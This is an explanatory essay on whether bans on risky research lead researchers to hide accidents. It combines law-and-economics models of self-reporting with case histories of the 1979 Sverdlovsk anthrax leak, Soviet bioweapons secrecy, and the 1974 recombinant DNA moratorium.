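# Do bans on risky research lead people to hide accidents?

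## Why a ban could change what gets reported

Governments and scientific bodies have restricted some research that could cause harm, including work on biological weapons, human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Some legislators want similar rules for advanced artificial intelligence. A restriction rarely ends the work everywhere at once. Some people stop, some move to a country, funder or institution that allows the work (relocation), and some continue in secret. Those who continue in secret can't report an accident without revealing the forbidden research. For instance, after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet Union, which was a party to the treaty banning biological weapons, blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

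It is harder to say whether bans in general lead people to hide accidents, partly because a ban can reduce both the number of accidents and the share that people report. Accidents may fall because fewer people do the dangerous work. A country might therefore have fewer accidents after a ban but less information about the ones that happen.

An accident is an unintended event in research that causes harm or exposes people to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and "incident" covers both. The reporting rate is the share of all incidents that people report. Nobody can calculate it from the number of reports alone, because ten reports could come from ten incidents or a thousand.

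### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in whom they bind and in what a person loses by breaking them, and so in how much a report gives away.

A ban forbids an activity outright, by treaty, criminal law or sporting code. A treaty binds states, so it reaches laboratory workers only through their government's laws or orders. If the government itself runs the forbidden programme, the office that would normally receive accident reports has as much reason to hide an accident as the laboratory does. Concealment means keeping an incident, or the work behind it, from those entitled to know, and in such a programme the state would be keeping it from everyone else.

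A criminal ban exposes individual researchers to prosecution. The legal scholar Hank Greely told the magazine New Humanist in 2022 that research on human embryonic stem cells was a felony in South Dakota, while a state agency in California was funding it with hundreds of millions of dollars. He advised stem cell researchers to do the work in California. When the work is legal in another state, researchers are more likely to move than to hide it.

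A funding ban withholds government money from an activity but may leave it legal with other funding. A scientist who breaks the ban risks losing grants and employment rather than going to prison, and one who finds a private sponsor doesn't break it. But if the duty to report accidents was a condition of government funding, officials may no longer learn of accidents in privately funded work. Funding rules can also discourage research they don't prohibit. The Dickey Amendment, a 1996 rider to an American bill, barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". According to New Humanist, the agency took this to rule out all research on gun violence until Congress clarified the law in 2018. A researcher who is unsure whether a rule covers a project has reason to fear reporting an accident, even if the work is legal.

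A moratorium, or pause, is a voluntary or imposed stop meant to last until rules or safeguards exist. People who expect it to end can wait, and they lose less by waiting than by giving up the work for good. Those who ignore a voluntary pause may face only their colleagues' disapproval.

Licensing allows an activity only to approved people or sites, under conditions such as inspection and accident reporting. British law, for example, requires separate licences for the scientist, the laboratory and the research programme in an animal experiment. The authorities already know about licensed work, so a laboratory that reports an accident reveals only the accident, though it may still lose its licence. Unlicensed work remains forbidden, so anyone doing it is in much the same position as someone working under a ban.

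### The decision to report

Consider a researcher who has had an accident and must decide whether to tell the authorities. Let *r* be the penalty that follows a report, and *b* the value of the help that a report brings, such as treatment for those exposed or a decontamination team. Let *f* be the penalty if the researcher hides the accident and the authorities find it, and *p* the chance that they will. A person who weighs only these things reports the accident when

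*r* − *b* < *p* × *f*

The left side is the net cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of hiding.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ban can change this comparison. Suppose that help is worth nothing to the researcher (*b* = 0) and that a hidden accident has a 30% chance of coming to light (*p* = 0.3). In legal work, let the penalty be 10 for reporting an accident (*r*) and 50 for hiding one that is later discovered (*f*). The expected penalty for hiding is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so the researcher reports. Now suppose a ban adds 100 to both penalties, because the authorities learn of the forbidden work whether the accident is reported or discovered. The penalty for reporting rises to 110, but the expected penalty for hiding rises only to 0.3 × 150 = 45, so the researcher hides the accident.

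The ban adds 100 to both penalties, but it reverses the decision because a researcher who reports is certain to face the increase, while one who hides faces it only three times in ten. In general, a ban with a penalty of *B* adds *B* to the expected penalty for reporting and *p* × *B* to that for hiding, which makes reporting worse by (1 − *p*) × *B* relative to hiding. In this example, reporting was better by 5 before the ban, so even a mild ban, with *B* above 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7, would make hiding the better choice.

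The authorities can look harder for hidden incidents. Once *p* exceeds 0.73, the loss from hiding exceeds 110 and the researcher reports again. They can also bring *r* below 45 with a safe harbour, a rule that lowers or removes the penalty for people who self-report, meaning they come forward before anyone else has found the incident. More valuable help would work too if it raised *b* above 65, but *b* counts only as far as the person deciding cares about it, and someone facing prison may give little weight to treatment for a stranger downwind.

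By the same arithmetic, a ban changes the researcher's decision only when *p* is between 0.2, the threshold for reporting in the legal laboratory, and 0.73, the threshold in the banned one. The researcher will probably report an explosion that the neighbours heard, and not report a needle-stick that nobody saw, whether or not the work is banned. Many near misses probably have a very low *p*, since they leave no casualties for a doctor to notice, so poor reporting of near misses in a banned field is weak evidence that the ban is to blame.

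### From one accident to a whole field

A ban's effect on a field of research also depends on how many projects continue after it and how often they have accidents. The following figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. Of 100 legal projects, 2% have an accident in a given year, and 80% of those accidents are reported. After a ban, some projects continue in secret. In a given year, 4% of these have an accident, on the assumption that people in hiding cannot easily call on safety officers or buy proper equipment, and 5% of those accidents are reported.

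| Projects | Accidents | Reported | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 legal | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 secret | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 30 secret | 1.2 | 0.06 | 1.14 |

If 10 projects continue after the ban, accidents fall by 80% and the number of hidden accidents barely changes. If 30 continue, accidents fall by 40%, but hidden accidents nearly triple. At these rates, the ban increases hidden accidents if at least 11 projects continue, but it increases total accidents only if more than 50 do. If 11 to 49 continue, the ban's supporters can correctly say that it reduced accidents, and its critics that it led to more hidden ones.

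Which side has the better case depends on how much more damage a hidden accident does than a reported one. With 30 secret projects, the ban reduces total harm if the damage is the same, and increases it if a hidden accident does more than about 2.1 times as much. The multiple may be small for a chemical burn, but it could be very large for an infection that can spread from an untreated patient.

The total should also include the projects that moved abroad. If 20 projects relocated and kept their old rates of accidents and concealment, they would have 0.4 accidents a year in total, including 0.08 hidden ones. The government that imposed the ban may never see the records of the country they moved to.

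### The economics of self-reporting

This reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Since a 1968 article by Gary Becker, the field has mostly treated offenders as people who compare the gain from an act with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting. In their model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and penalises those it finds to have done harm, while anyone who comes forward faces a different penalty, *r*. People report when *r* is at most *p* times the penalty for being found out. This is the inequality above without the term for help. The model assumes that acts always cause harm, but Kaplow and Shavell show that the reporting condition is the same when harm occurs only with some probability, as when a firm takes precautions against leaks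 and reports those that happen anyway.

Their main result is that if the authority sets *r*, the fine for those who report, equal to the expected penalty for hiding, it gets the reports without losing deterrence, because a person deciding whether to commit the act expects to pay the same amount either way. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) illustrate this in *Public Enforcement of Law* with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine for hiding is $100, so a fine of $95 for those who come forward brings in reports and barely reduces deterrence.

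For the banned laboratory, cutting the penalty from 150 to just under 45 for those who report themselves would deter violations about as well as before. A ban and a high reporting rate are therefore compatible in principle, but the discount is steep. Kaplow and Shavell remarked that real discounts for admitting harmful conduct are often modest, even where punishment is far from certain. A legislature that has just declared some research intolerable may find it especially hard to let a violator off with less than a third of the usual penalty.

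In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (1999), the economist Robert Innes extended the theory to what happens after the harm is done. In his analysis, firms that report violations always carry out an efficient clean-up, while firms that stay silent clean up only when the authorities catch them. This is the main theoretical reason to think that a hidden accident does more harm than a reported one. Innes pursued the subject in a second article, *Self-Policing and Optimal Law Enforcement When Violator Remediation is Valuable* (1999).

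A later result gives less reason to expect that a safe harbour would get accidents reported under a ban. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) models violators who differ in how easy they are to catch. It finds that under the best scheme, only those with a high enough risk of being caught report themselves. A ban presumably leaves fewer people in that group, because researchers who expect to be caught give up or leave, and those who continue think that nobody will find them.

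A researcher who faces the maximum penalty for doing forbidden work at all has little more to fear from skipping a safety check or concealing an infection. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". Such penalties provide no marginal deterrence, the economists' term for whatever restrains people who have already decided to break the law from doing something worse. In the worked example, if 110 were the heaviest penalty the law could impose, *r* and *f* would both be 110, and reporting would never bring a lower expected penalty than concealment, however likely discovery was. Polinsky and Shavell add that leaving room to punish worse offences much more heavily may mean setting the penalties for lesser offences too low to deter them.

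So far *p* has been fixed, but people who break the law can work to lower it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argued that any penalty discourages the violation but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not being caught. If a ban led the researcher to keep no records and hire only trusted friends, and *p* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, hiding would cost 30 instead of 45, and a safe harbour would have to be more generous to match it. In the example, a penalty for hiding of more than 367 would restore reporting, but Sanchirico objects that such a penalty also gives people who still cover up a reason to conceal the cover-up. Sanchirico favours investigative methods that exploit lapses of memory and fragile agreements among conspirators.

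Innes (2001) observed in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* that people who report their violations don't need to spend effort avoiding detection, and that saving is an argument for leniency. However, leniency can interact badly with heavy penalties. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled price-fixing firms that spend money on avoiding detection. They found that a higher fine can lead these firms to overcharge customers by more, but only when a leniency programme is in force. The result may not carry over to research laboratories, but it suggests that a safe harbour added to a severe ban needs testing before anyone relies on it.

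The theory also offers an argument for bans. Polinsky and Shavell note that rules which require care, but free people from liability once they have taken it, tend to produce too much of the dangerous activity, because those people do not pay for the harm that remains. A licence can work the same way. Polinsky and Shavell also compare penalties for a dangerous act with penalties for the harm it causes. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage, a $1 million penalty for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million penalty for the leak, and more owners could pay it. A ban on research likewise penalises the act. The reporting problem arises when the authorities do not know the tank exists and would learn of it from the leak.

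This argument assumes that people know the penalties and weigh them before deciding whether to report. Some will report an accident out of conscience or because a colleague is ill, and some will hide one out of embarrassment even though the work was legal. The decision also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, which may be far from the true chance. In a model by Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020), some offenders rely on fixed impressions of how hard the authorities are looking unless the authorities reveal it. If such people overestimate the chance of being caught, a ban may lead to less concealment than it would if they knew the true chance.

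Attitudes to risk can make people more or less willing to report. A cautious person will accept a certain fine somewhat above 45 to avoid a 30% chance of a fine of 150. Prison may have the opposite effect. Kaplow and Shavell conjectured that the first year of a sentence hurts more than an additional one. If so, a short certain sentence is worse than a small chance of a long one with the same expected prison time, and a criminal ban would need a larger discount for reporting than a system of fines.

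Kaplow and Shavell also model an offender who acts alone and whose offense is already over. A researcher who reports an accident may lose a project that was meant to run for years, and may implicate everyone else in the laboratory. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studies groups of offenders under a policy that bases leniency on the order in which they confess. When several people know about an accident, such a policy could give each of them a reason to report it quickly, before the others do.

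### Why the claim is hard to test

The first obstacle is that nobody counts hidden accidents. In the hypothetical field above, official reports fall by 99% if 10 secret projects survive and by 96% if 30 do. A ministry with no other data could read either figure as proof that the ban had nearly eliminated accidents, although in the second case more than half as many were happening as before the ban. A safe harbour that raises the reporting rate can lead to the opposite mistake, because it will make a field look more dangerous in the year it takes effect.

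People may also hide accidents for reasons other than a ban. Armies and companies did so long before anyone outlawed the research, to protect military plans, trade secrets or reputations. A military laboratory that hides an anthrax leak might have hidden it even without a treaty. To attribute concealment to a ban, one has to show that concealment increased after the ban or that the people involved kept quiet because of it.

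Governments tend to ban the work that looks most dangerous, so a banned field may have had more accidents, and worse ones, before the ban. Someone who simply compared it with legal research would then blame the ban for harm caused by the work itself. The same comparison could understate any drop in the share of accidents reported, because severe accidents are harder to hide than trivial ones.

Three comparisons help, though each has gaps. The first is between the same field before and after a rule. This accounts for habits of secrecy that predate the ban, since they appear in both periods. But legislatures often act just after a scandal, when both accidents and reporting are unusual, and people may take time to notice a change. Polinsky and Shavell consider a case in which offenders need at least a year to realize that enforcement has become stricter.

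Researchers can also compare banned work with legal work from the same period. The best comparisons are between projects that are otherwise alike, for example when a ban applies to an experiment on only one side of a border or only under one source of funding. If people hide accidents because they fear the penalty, they should hide more of them under a criminal ban than under a funding ban, and fewer where a safe harbour protects people who report.

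The third comparison is between official reports and independent evidence, such as hospital records, blood tests of laboratory staff, anonymous surveys or archives opened by a later government. Only this kind of evidence directly shows hidden accidents, but it tends to come late and is more likely to include accidents that made people visibly ill.

Some laws have changed the penalty for reporting without changing whether the underlying activity is legal. Examples include laws that protect pilots who report errors and drug users who call for help in an overdose. These laws isolate the effect of *r* better than any ban on research does. The overdose laws are the closer parallel to a ban because the caller reveals an illegal act by asking for help. But the caller may also save a friend's life, so *b* is much larger than in most laboratory accidents.

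## The Soviet bioweapons programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The best-known accident in banned research happened in a weapons programme that the Soviet government ran in breach of a treaty it had joined. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. States that join it promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons designed to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping them for use in weapons, or in larger amounts than peaceful work justifies, breaks the treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war.

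The convention has no inspection system. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the original British draft provided for on-site verification and banned research, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A government that suspects a violation can make a formal complaint but has no right to send its own inspectors into another country's laboratories.

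### Expansion under the treaty

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving little, and according to one of its scientists the military command considered closing it. Instead, Leitenberg writes, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) puts the workforce at some 60,000 people by the late 1980s. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines.

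The treaty does not seem to have caused the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes it partly to biologists who wanted money for modern genetics and knew that the armed forces would provide it, and partly to generals who feared falling behind the United States. Soviet officials also distrusted President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons. Scientists in the programme had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were still working on them.

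American agencies had encouraged this belief. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send false messages about a continuing American programme, and stopped only in mid-1971. It is unclear whether the messages influenced the Soviet decision. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, thought the mistaken belief may have greatly increased Soviet work on anthrax. The lack of inspections may also have contributed to Soviet suspicion. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

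### The leak of April 1979

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city in the Urals that had 1.2 million people in 1979. An army microbiology institute stood in Compound 19, a closed district in the south of the city. The fullest account of the accident is in Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, by researchers who had studied the outbreak and interviewed scientists, doctors and technicians. They write that on 2 April 1979 a day crew removed two filters from an exhaust system to check them. The night crew did not get the message and started the equipment. After workers noticed the problem, they took three hours to shut everything down, while anthrax spores escaped through a chimney. The head of the shift told the compound's commander. He informed the defence ministry in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet.

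The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Patients had fever, coughs and trouble breathing, and those who died usually did so about three days after symptoms began. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Most of them had lived or worked downwind of the compound.

Officials blamed the outbreak on meat. Posters and newspaper articles warned residents against uninspected meat and sick animals, and inspectors at highway checkpoints burned meat coming into the city from the south. Local people had reason to believe the explanation, because anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle were dying of it that spring. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party's chief in the region, later said the official conclusion was that a dog had carried the disease.

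The KGB then confiscated the hospital and public health records, but local pathologists kept notes and tissue samples from their autopsies.

### Thirteen years of denial

News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace what followed through declassified American documents. American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March 1980 the American government asked the Soviet Union to explain the outbreak. The Soviet news agency TASS answered with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of trying to cast doubt on the convention and speed up the arms race.

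The Soviet explanation became more detailed over time. *The 1979 Anthrax Leak* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) reports that in 1986 the Soviet health ministry attributed the outbreak to bone meal made from infected cattle, and that Soviet officials also gave their explanation to a conference reviewing the convention. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented it to scientists in the United States and reported 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

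Some of their listeners found this explanation persuasive. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. American intelligence agencies never accepted it. But scientists had a reason to doubt the agencies about Sverdlovsk, because they had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators failed to substantiate.

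The Soviet leadership also denied having a bioweapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev did so repeatedly, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme.

In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President Bush privately that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". Asked why he had kept silent, he replied that "nobody asked me about it". He also said that the head of the KGB had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped after the accident, but that the military had moved the work elsewhere. It went to Stepnogorsk,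 in Kazakhstan.

Russian officials later contradicted Yeltsin's admission. In 1998 a Russian general told an interviewer that the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax bacteria in 1979, for testing vaccines. Under Vladimir Putin, the government again said that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

### How Meselson's team found the source

Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk since before 1986, and he took a team there in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports the results. The hospital records were gone, so the team used other sources to work out who had died. The most useful was a list of 68 names that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB files to compensate families. The team compared it with gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims,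 pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and several hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill.

The team counted 66 deaths, after dropping three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding one unidentified man. It also identified 11 survivors. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and plotted where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military institute to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked outside it. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.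 Farther out, animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

The team dated the release to Monday 2 April using wind records and the movements of five patients who were army reservists. The five lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended reserve classes at a base inside the strip. The classes started that morning and the men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day, on or after 2 April. Airport records show the wind blowing along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April. It did not do so again before the first patient fell ill, and winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month.

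Contaminated meat could not easily produce this pattern. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had also already reported signs from the autopsies that the victims inhaled the spores. The reservists' daytime exposure is hard to reconcile with the later account of a mistake by the night crew, and one of the two must be wrong about the hour. But both place the release at the same institute on the same date.

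The study leaves other questions open. The team interviewed no one inside Compound 19, so it may have missed deaths among people who lived there. It estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that defensive research could perhaps explain, while American weapons specialists thought the true figure was in pounds. Meselson and colleagues said they did not know what the institute had been doing or why the spores escaped. They proved that there was a leak, but the evidence that the work broke the treaty comes from Yeltsin and from scientists who left the programme.

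### What the silence cost

Doctors in Sverdlovsk spent the first days of the outbreak treating a disease they had not identified, while the army knew what it was. In the case data that Meselson and colleagues published, 21 of the 62 deaths with a known date had occurred by the end of 11 April, the day laboratory tests confirmed anthrax. Inhaled anthrax can look like flu at first, and patients need the right antibiotics early. Researchers writing in Scientific American believe that local health authorities might have saved more people if they had known what they were facing.

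An early warning could also have protected people who were not yet ill. Anthrax spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, and at least 27 of those who died developed symptoms on 12 April or later, ten days or more after the release. About 7,000 people lived in the worst-affected area outside the neighbouring army base, few enough for medical teams to reach quickly with antibiotics.

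The false explanation also misdirected some of the response. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens, tested their meat and gave preventive antibiotics to their households, although the disease does not spread from person to person and the people at risk were those who had been downwind. Other measures suited an airborne release better. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the affected district, and from mid-April clinics there vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. Someone who knew the truth may have guided these decisions without explaining them, or local officials may just have been thorough.

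No one knows how many people died because of the secrecy. Some patients would have died even with the best care, and civilian doctors identified anthrax within nine days without the army's help.

### Accidents hidden without a treaty

The Soviet state also hid accidents in work that no treaty prohibited. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the same part of the Urals. The authorities moved thousands of people out of contaminated villages but did not publicly confirm the accident until 1989. This secrecy must have had causes other than a treaty ban, such as the wish to protect a military programme and the government's reputation.

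The closest parallel to Sverdlovsk is a 1971 outbreak of smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan. Ten people caught the disease and three, all unvaccinated, died. The Soviet Union had not reported a case for ten years. Its armed forces tested biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea, and the first patient was a young fisheries researcher who had just returned from a voyage that passed the island. Tucker and Zilinskas published the formerly secret Soviet medical report with an analysis by the physician Alan Zelicoff. The report suggested that the researcher caught smallpox in a port along the route, but she told Zelicoff that she never left the ship, and the date she fell ill fits an infection at sea.

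Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet chief sanitary physician, said in 2001 that a weapons test had infected the researcher. He said that when he told Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, Andropov ordered "that not another word be said about it". Burgasov is a poor witness, since he had defended the tainted-meat story and wrongly claimed that everyone infected in Aralsk had died. A later set of expert comments, also titled *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, leaves open whether she caught the disease from a weapons test or from someone on shore.

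Whatever the outbreak's origin, the government kept it secret. It did not tell the World Health Organization, despite an international agreement requiring it to. Local doctors, who had no reason to expect smallpox, took about six weeks to recognise it. They then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city. As in Sverdlovsk, doctors had to identify the disease themselves, and a large public health effort followed without any admission abroad.

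Developing and testing biological weapons was still legal in 1971. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was already negotiating the convention that year and may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. But Tucker and Zilinskas note that Soviet authorities often hid ordinary epidemics because they hurt the country's image, so they might also have hidden a case imported from Afghanistan.

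Western governments also hid trials and accidents when their weapons programmes were legal. In 1950 an American navy ship sprayed bacteria over San Francisco to see how a germ attack would spread. The navy thought the bacteria harmless, and residents learned of the trial only in the 1970s. In 1952 a British trawler sailed through a cloud of plague bacteria during a secret trial off the Isle of Lewis. Officials chose not to warn the crew and watched discreetly for signs of illness, but none appeared. Three workers at Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, died of infections they had caught there between 1951 and 1964, and the army did not publicly acknowledge this until the 1970s. However, when a scientist at Porton Down, the British research centre, died of plague in 1962, newspapers reported it at the time.

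Judging by these cases, the Soviet army would probably have hidden the Sverdlovsk leak even without the convention. The commander's first order was to keep quiet, and a similar order would have been normal in 1957 or 1971.

### What the treaty added

The treaty made the programme more secret. Zilinskas writes that it was classified above even the nuclear weapons programme because, unlike nuclear weapons, it was about to become illegal. A special clearance restricted knowledge of it to a few people, and Biopreparat's civilian work served as cover. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before moving to the United States in 1992, calls the work one of the most closely guarded secrets of the Cold War. The Soviet documents that would show officials' reasons are still closed, so Zilinskas's explanation rests largely on interviews with scientists who were too junior to take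 part in the decisions.

The convention also gave the Soviet government a reason to lie to other governments. It never had to explain the Aralsk outbreak to them because, as far as anyone knows, American intelligence did not detect it. When reports of Sverdlovsk reached the West, the United States demanded an explanation because the convention was in force, and a truthful answer would have exposed a violation. The Soviet government therefore needed a story that could withstand questions from foreign scientists, and it sent doctors abroad to defend one. But the treaty does not explain how the story began, because posters in Sverdlovsk had attributed the outbreak to meat months before any foreign government asked about it.

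The government could have admitted the leak in 1980 by saying that the anthrax had escaped from vaccine research. The treaty allows such research, and officials at the institute said in the early 1990s that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979. This explanation would still have hidden the weapons work, but it would have given doctors and the public the truth about how people became infected. One possible reason the government didn't do this is that any admission would have led foreign experts to ask for a visit and to ask how much anthrax the institute had. Ordinary military secrecy and reluctance to admit a deadly mistake are equally plausible reasons.

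The government denied the Sverdlovsk leak for thirteen years, but it concealed the Kyshtym explosion for more than thirty, and the Aralsk report reached Western researchers only after thirty. The length of the denial is therefore a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Sverdlovsk came to light sooner even though the government had more to lose by admitting it. This may be partly because the leak happened in a large city and killed many more people than the smallpox did. The convention probably helped as well, by giving foreign governments and scientists grounds to keep asking. A ban can therefore lead outsiders to investigate an accident more persistently, even if it also makes the people responsible more determined to hide it.

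In the earlier model's terms, the convention raised *r*, the penalty for reporting, but did little to raise *p*, the chance of discovery, because it provided no inspections. The penalty for hiding, *f*, also turned out to be small. The United States never made a formal complaint about Sverdlovsk. Tucker and Zilinskas observe that even after the whole programme became public, other countries imposed no sanctions on Moscow, and nobody responsible faced international consequences. Given those values, a government that weighed only the penalties would have hidden the leak.

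But the ban's supporters can point to the countries that did stop. The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses, so it no longer had a weapons programme in which accidents could happen. Nixon made that decision in 1969, before the convention existed, but the convention made it harder for a later president to reverse. Most countries that joined are not known to have started a weapons programme afterwards. If they have none, the convention may have prevented accidents, though there is no way to count them.

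A lack of known accidents is weaker evidence that none happened than it would be under a treaty with inspections. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, outsiders learned its full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Its smaller accidents also stayed hidden. In 1988 a researcher at a Biopreparat virus institute died after a needle accident, and a colleague later survived an infection with the same virus. Russian doctors described the second case in a medical journal in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

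## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed

The biologists who developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s published their work and asked for limits on it themselves, unlike Soviet weapons scientists, who worked in secret for the state. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually insert a piece into a carrier, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), and put the carrier into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

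The first dispute was over an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He intended to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg postponed this part of the work. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge.

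### The moratorium of 1974

Berg's committee replied with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee also advised caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask anyone to stop. Berg said in an interview (DNA Learning Center, *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*) that "moratorium" was the wrong word for a request that covered only certain experiments.

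The letter gave no end date, asking scientists to wait until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. But it called for an international meeting early in 1975, so anyone who stopped could expect a decision within months.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants, some 60 of them from outside the United States. They replaced the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with restrictions graded by risk. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, they kept the most dangerous experiments off-limits and allowed others under suitable containment. On the day the conference ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded work.

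*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for an American bioethics commission in 1997, found no known violations of the moratorium. Johnson, in a review of how recombinant insulin was developed, recalls that work stopped in Johnson's own organisation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", but nobody could have known that, because nobody inspected laboratories.

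Still, the lack of known violations is stronger evidence of compliance here than it would be in a large or secretive field. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their members met often and knew what their rivals were attempting. As Fredrickson notes, the main reward in science is credit for being first, and a researcher can't claim credit without describing the experiment. But someone could do a forbidden experiment, wait for the rules to change and publish it as later work. A team in San Francisco did something close to this in 1977.

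The moratorium was also easy to comply with. It covered few experiments and was likely to be short, and many of the people it affected thought the danger was real. Some later changed their minds. James Watson, who had signed the letter, went on to call the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. If it had lasted for years, more scientists might have come to agree with him while it was still in force.

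### The NIH guidelines

NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment meant the design of the laboratory, and biological containment meant the use of plasmids and bacteria unlikely to survive or spread outside it. Researchers could use a plasmid only after NIH had certified it. Each project's lead scientist had to investigate problems with containment and report them in writing to NIH and to the university's biosafety committee.

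These rules were closer to licensing than to a ban. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, but Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily. Researchers who moved abroad would not necessarily have escaped rules. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, said every country capable of the experiments had begun work on safety measures after Asilomar. The guidelines are still in force, though a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them.

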